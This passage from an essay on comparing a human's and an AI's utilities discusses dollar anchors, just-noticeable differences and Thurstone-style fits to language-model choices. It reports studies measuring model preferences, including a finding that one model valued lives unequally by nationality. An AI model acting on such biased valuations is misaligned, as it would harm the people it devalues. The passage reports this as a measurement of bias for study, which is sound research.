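The two answers differ by a factor of about 250,000. Fixing the human's value at 1 makes the chicken's value tiny under the second hypothesis, so the first supplies nearly all of the chicken's average value. Fixing the chicken's value at 1 makes the human's value enormous under the second hypothesis, which then supplies nearly all of the human's average value. The hypothesis that assigns the anchor less value relative to everything else gets larger numbers and so more influence. The same happens with two agents. In the earlier table, fixing the step from P to Best at 1 gave A very large utilities because A cares little about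 that step.

We can't avoid the choice by asking how much money the person would pay to save each life under each hypothesis, because that makes the dollar the anchor and assumes that a dollar is worth the same under both. Between people, this assumption is doubtful, since most of us think a rich person can give up $100 more easily than a poor one can. For an AI, the value of money depends on what the AI wants and whether anyone lets it spend the money.

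Even utilities that are all in dollars may lack a common unit. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households and two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. The second reform does less harm if we convert each household's utility into dollars at one set of reference prices and add up the losses, but the first does less harm if we measure the losses in a unit that the households do share, an equal proportional increase in everything they consume. The dollar figures have no shared unit because, at some levels of consumption, no small change would raise all three at the same rate.

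An operator who relies on a language model to put preferences into dollars may also get inconsistent values. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If the person would pay up to $300 for one flight and $350 for a second, and each costs $250, the price of the second would have to rise by $50. The models' average answers to the two kinds of question showed large inconsistencies, so no single set of dollar values could reproduce them, and repeated questioning did not remove the problem.

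### Just-noticeable differences

Another possible unit is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested measuring pleasure in this unit in 1881. In a later example from Luce, nobody can tell a cup of coffee with n grains of sugar from one with n + 1, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, but not between the first cup and the thousandth. We can represent such a person by a utility function u and a threshold δ, where the person strictly prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) exceeds δ. The number of thresholds between two options measures how strongly the person prefers one to the other.

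Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, point out that this count doesn't depend on the scale of u. If we multiply u by ten, δ grows tenfold too. Dividing each person's utilities by their own δ therefore gives everyone the same unit, using only their choices. The results often match common moral views. For example, a disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres from the parking space to the door, while others may not, so the nearer space is worth more thresholds to that driver.

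Argenziano and Gilboa derive a rule for society from one main axiom. When a change affects only one person's goods, society must prefer it exactly when that person does, and must be indifferent if that person can't tell the difference. It follows that society adds up everyone's utilities, each divided by that person's δ. The axiom is attractive, but it makes society give more weight to people who can detect smaller differences, and it is not obvious that these people have more at stake.

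*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* questions whether just-noticeable differences are equal even for one person using one sense. Someone can notice the step from no weight to a barely noticeable weight, and the step from there to a slightly heavier one, without having grounds for calling the steps equal. The threshold is also partly a convention. Psychologists usually count a difference as noticeable if a person detects it 75% of the time. An agent that chooses at random a fifth of the time never favours an option more than 90% of the time, so with a 95% threshold it would have no just-noticeable difference. A program that never makes a mistake has a just-noticeable difference of zero, so its utilities would be infinite.

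### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers who estimate the utilities of language models use the same idea in statistical form. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) describes the family of methods. Each option has a hidden utility, random noise from a fixed distribution moves each utility up or down, and the option with the higher total wins. Noise that follows a bell curve gives the model of the psychologist Louis Thurstone. A slightly different distribution gives the Bradley–Terry model, in which

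probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^−[U(x) − U(y)])

The noise sets the unit here. A utility difference of 1 means that the agent chooses the better option 73% of the time, and a difference of 1.1 means 75%, which is the threshold psychologists usually use.

Suppose H and two copies of A all choose in this way, but with different amounts of noise. H and the careless copy choose as if their original utilities were multiplied by 2 before the noise was added, and the careful copy chooses as if its original utilities were multiplied by 10. Both copies have A's preferences over lotteries.

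| | H | Careless copy of A | Careful copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it chooses Best over P | 73% | 55% | 73% |
| How often it chooses P over Worst | 73% | 86% | 99.99% |
| Fitted gain from Worst to P | 1 | 1.8 | 9 |

The difference between H's gain and A's is 0.8 for the careless copy and 8 for the careful one, although the copies want the same things. A language model's temperature setting produces this effect directly. When a model answers with a single letter, halving the temperature doubles the logarithm of the odds between the two letters, which doubles every Bradley–Terry utility. A 73% preference becomes 88%.

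*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and fitted a Thurstone model to each one's answers. The more capable models chose more decisively and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Their utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes, which is evidence that their fitted utilities are closer to vNM utilities.

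Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a similar pattern when 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They measured the strength of a model's preferences by the average distance of its fitted choice probabilities from 50%. Strength correlated with capability, at 0.51 for answering questions and 0.55 for professional tasks. If choice noise sets the unit, more capable models will therefore tend to have larger utilities, and an operator could see the gap widen between model generations even if the models' goals stayed the same.

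*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides some evidence against the idea that decisive models care more. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the fitting on seven models and found that saving more members of the same religion, animal species or country almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer. Yet performance did not reliably improve when they offered models high-utility outcomes as rewards for doing tasks well. The fitted utilities ranked outcomes sensibly but did not measure how much a model would do to get them.

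How choices are collected also affects the unit. Many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and average the results, while Wang and colleagues estimate the bias separately and remove it. Suppose a model's preference for x over y is worth 1 unit and its bias towards the first option is worth 3. It chooses x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when x comes second, an average of 55%. Averaging therefore gives a fitted utility difference of 0.2, a fifth of the 1 unit that removing the bias gives. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that always picks the same position is expressing indifference, and averaging does make their fits more accurate, but the model in this example isn't indifferent.

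The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* allows a different amount of noise for each outcome. Multiplying all the average utilities and all the noise by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the Thurstone model needs another convention to set its unit. Fixing the typical amount of noise gives decisive models larger utilities. Fixing the spread of the average utilities removes that effect, but this is variance normalisation again, so the unit depends on which outcomes are listed.

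Some of the study's results don't need a shared unit. Mazeika and colleagues compare models by the angle between their lists of utilities, which ignores each model's unit. They also report that changing the temperature hardly affects the average utilities, with correlations above 0.99. Correlation ignores scale too, so this result shows that the pattern of utilities is stable, but their size could still change. They also measure the standard deviation between the utilities of similarly capable models, which does depend on size. It falls as models become more capable, but we can conclude that the models' values are converging only if the convention for scaling each model's utilities is a good one.

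Exchange rates between goods are also independent of the unit of utility, because they depend only on which amounts a model finds equally good. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. An operator who would trade them one for one therefore differs from the model by a factor of about ten, whatever scale we use for each utility. Mazeika and colleagues combine rates from several models by taking the geometric mean, which gives the same result whichever good is the anchor. In Garrabrant's example, the geometric mean would be 1,000 chickens per human.

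The rates depend on the question. A critic reran the experiment and got 6.2 American lives for each Japanese life, but 1.7 after rewording the options to state who would die as well as who would be saved. One of the original researchers replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, and agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. The factor between H and GPT-4o doesn't depend on the utility scale, but it can change with the question GPT-4o is asked.

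*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) presents a stronger challenge. If the noise has the same distribution for every option, an agent that usually prefers x to y and y to z must prefer x to z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Seven models broke this rule more often than chance could explain on nearly every task, including judging jokes and comparing the populations of cities. *Utility Engineering* lets the noise vary between outcomes, so its method can accommodate some of these violations, but not a cycle in the majority choices. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B produced such a cycle when asked whom a runaway car should hit. It usually chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

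Chawla and colleagues often got better predictions by assuming that a model switches between several consistent rankings, although one ranking was enough for some models and tasks. Noise in the model's choices can then come from this switching. A model that strongly prefers P to R half the time and R to P the other half looks indifferent. The fit would give it a small utility difference when it has two large ones in opposite directions. H would then need to compare each of the model's rankings with H's own and know how often the model uses each.

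### A value judgement or a missing fact

Writers who accept that preferences don't fix the exchange rate still disagree about what would. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* divides economists into three groups. The first holds that comparisons are value judgements and have no place in economic policy. The second agrees that they are value judgements but accepts them as a basis for policies such as progressive taxation. The third treats them as part of science.

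The variety of possible units supports the view that comparisons are value judgements. Shifting probability from Worst to Best and shifting it from Worst to P are equally objective operations, and further observation of H's and A's choices can't show which of them should count as one unit. The purpose of the comparison, such as treating two operators fairly, can decide it. On this view H can declare a unit, and the gap then has a definite size, but only for people who accept the declaration.

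Everyday comparisons support the view that there are facts about whose satisfaction is stronger. Most people agree that a healthy young passenger should give up a bus seat to someone who is pregnant, because standing is harder for her. They seem to be responding to facts about tiredness and discomfort, which they could get wrong. If people's satisfactions differ in strength in this way, Robbins's argument shows only that the strengths are hard to measure. The strengths would be facts that people's rankings of lotteries don't capture.

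For an AI, it isn't clear what those facts would be. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear models to predict a language model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger language models. This suggests that something inside the larger models tracks what they prefer. But the linear models were trained on the fitted utilities, so their predictions are in whatever unit the fit used. To get a unit from the activity itself, we would need a theory of which internal quantity corresponds to how strongly an agent wants something, and that theory would have to apply to H's brain as well.
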